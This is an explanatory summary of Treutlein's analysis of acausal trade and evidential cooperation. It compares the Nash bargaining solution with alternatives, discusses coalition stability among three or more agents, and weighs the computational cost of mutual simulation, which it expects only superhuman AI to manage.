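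The theorem requires everyone to use the same weights, but many different sets of weights would work. It therefore supports only part of the conclusion in a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, which says that there is one optimal compromise morality for the whole universe and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade.

One proposal is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary by the same amount, then add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than with no deal, and gives an example in which one player falls from 0 to −1 while the other rises from 0 to 3. The first player would have no reason to take part. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal. It gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84.

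One argument for the Nash bargaining solution is that other civilisations would probably find it too. It follows from a few plausible axioms, and Treutlein's Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein concedes that John Nash's fame and the solution's head start may explain some of this difference. The number of papers by human economists is also weak evidence about what aliens would find obvious. Armstrong expects agents with different ideas of fairness to have more trouble reaching a deal, which would shrink the network of traders. Treutlein doesn't know how much agents would lose by choosing different bargaining solutions.

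With three or more agents, some may prefer to cooperate in a smaller group. Suppose three agents each get 3 without a deal, and the Nash solution gives two of them 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The third can do little for the other two, who could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

Treutlein proves that when payoffs add up across places, there is always an outcome that no group could improve on for all its members. The proof assumes that agents outside the group may respond with the least helpful deal they could sensibly make among themselves. But such an outcome can be worse for somebody than no cooperation. In one example, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperating. The first two can get 8 each by working together, which cuts the third's payoff to 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and leaves the third with 15.

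### The cost of working it out

LaVictoire called the FairBot results "a far cry from a practical approach". Grounded FairBot avoids the long proof search, but it has to run the opponent's actual program. A distant agent would first have to work out which programs might be running elsewhere and how common each is.

Treutlein expects acausal trade by mutual simulation to be feasible only for superhuman AI systems. He sees no principled line between such trade and ECL, although ECL seems less demanding because it relies on agents being alike and doesn't require simulation. To know what its own choice indicates, an agent has to work out what a similar but not identical agent would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that other agent is trying to work out the same thing about it. The first agent can't settle its beliefs and then choose, because committing to respond in a certain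 way may change what the other does. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this problem with reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans. Treutlein replies that people need some beliefs about other agents anyway, and should improve their guesses where they can.

They would also have to guess what the other cooperators value. Treutlein leaves open whether humans can make useful progress on this or whether only superintelligent AI could.

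If humans followed the simple rule of looking for a compromise with plausible axioms and adopting it, similar agents might do the same without anyone simulating anyone. Treutlein presents this as a judgement about psychological plausibility and does not support it with an equilibrium analysis.
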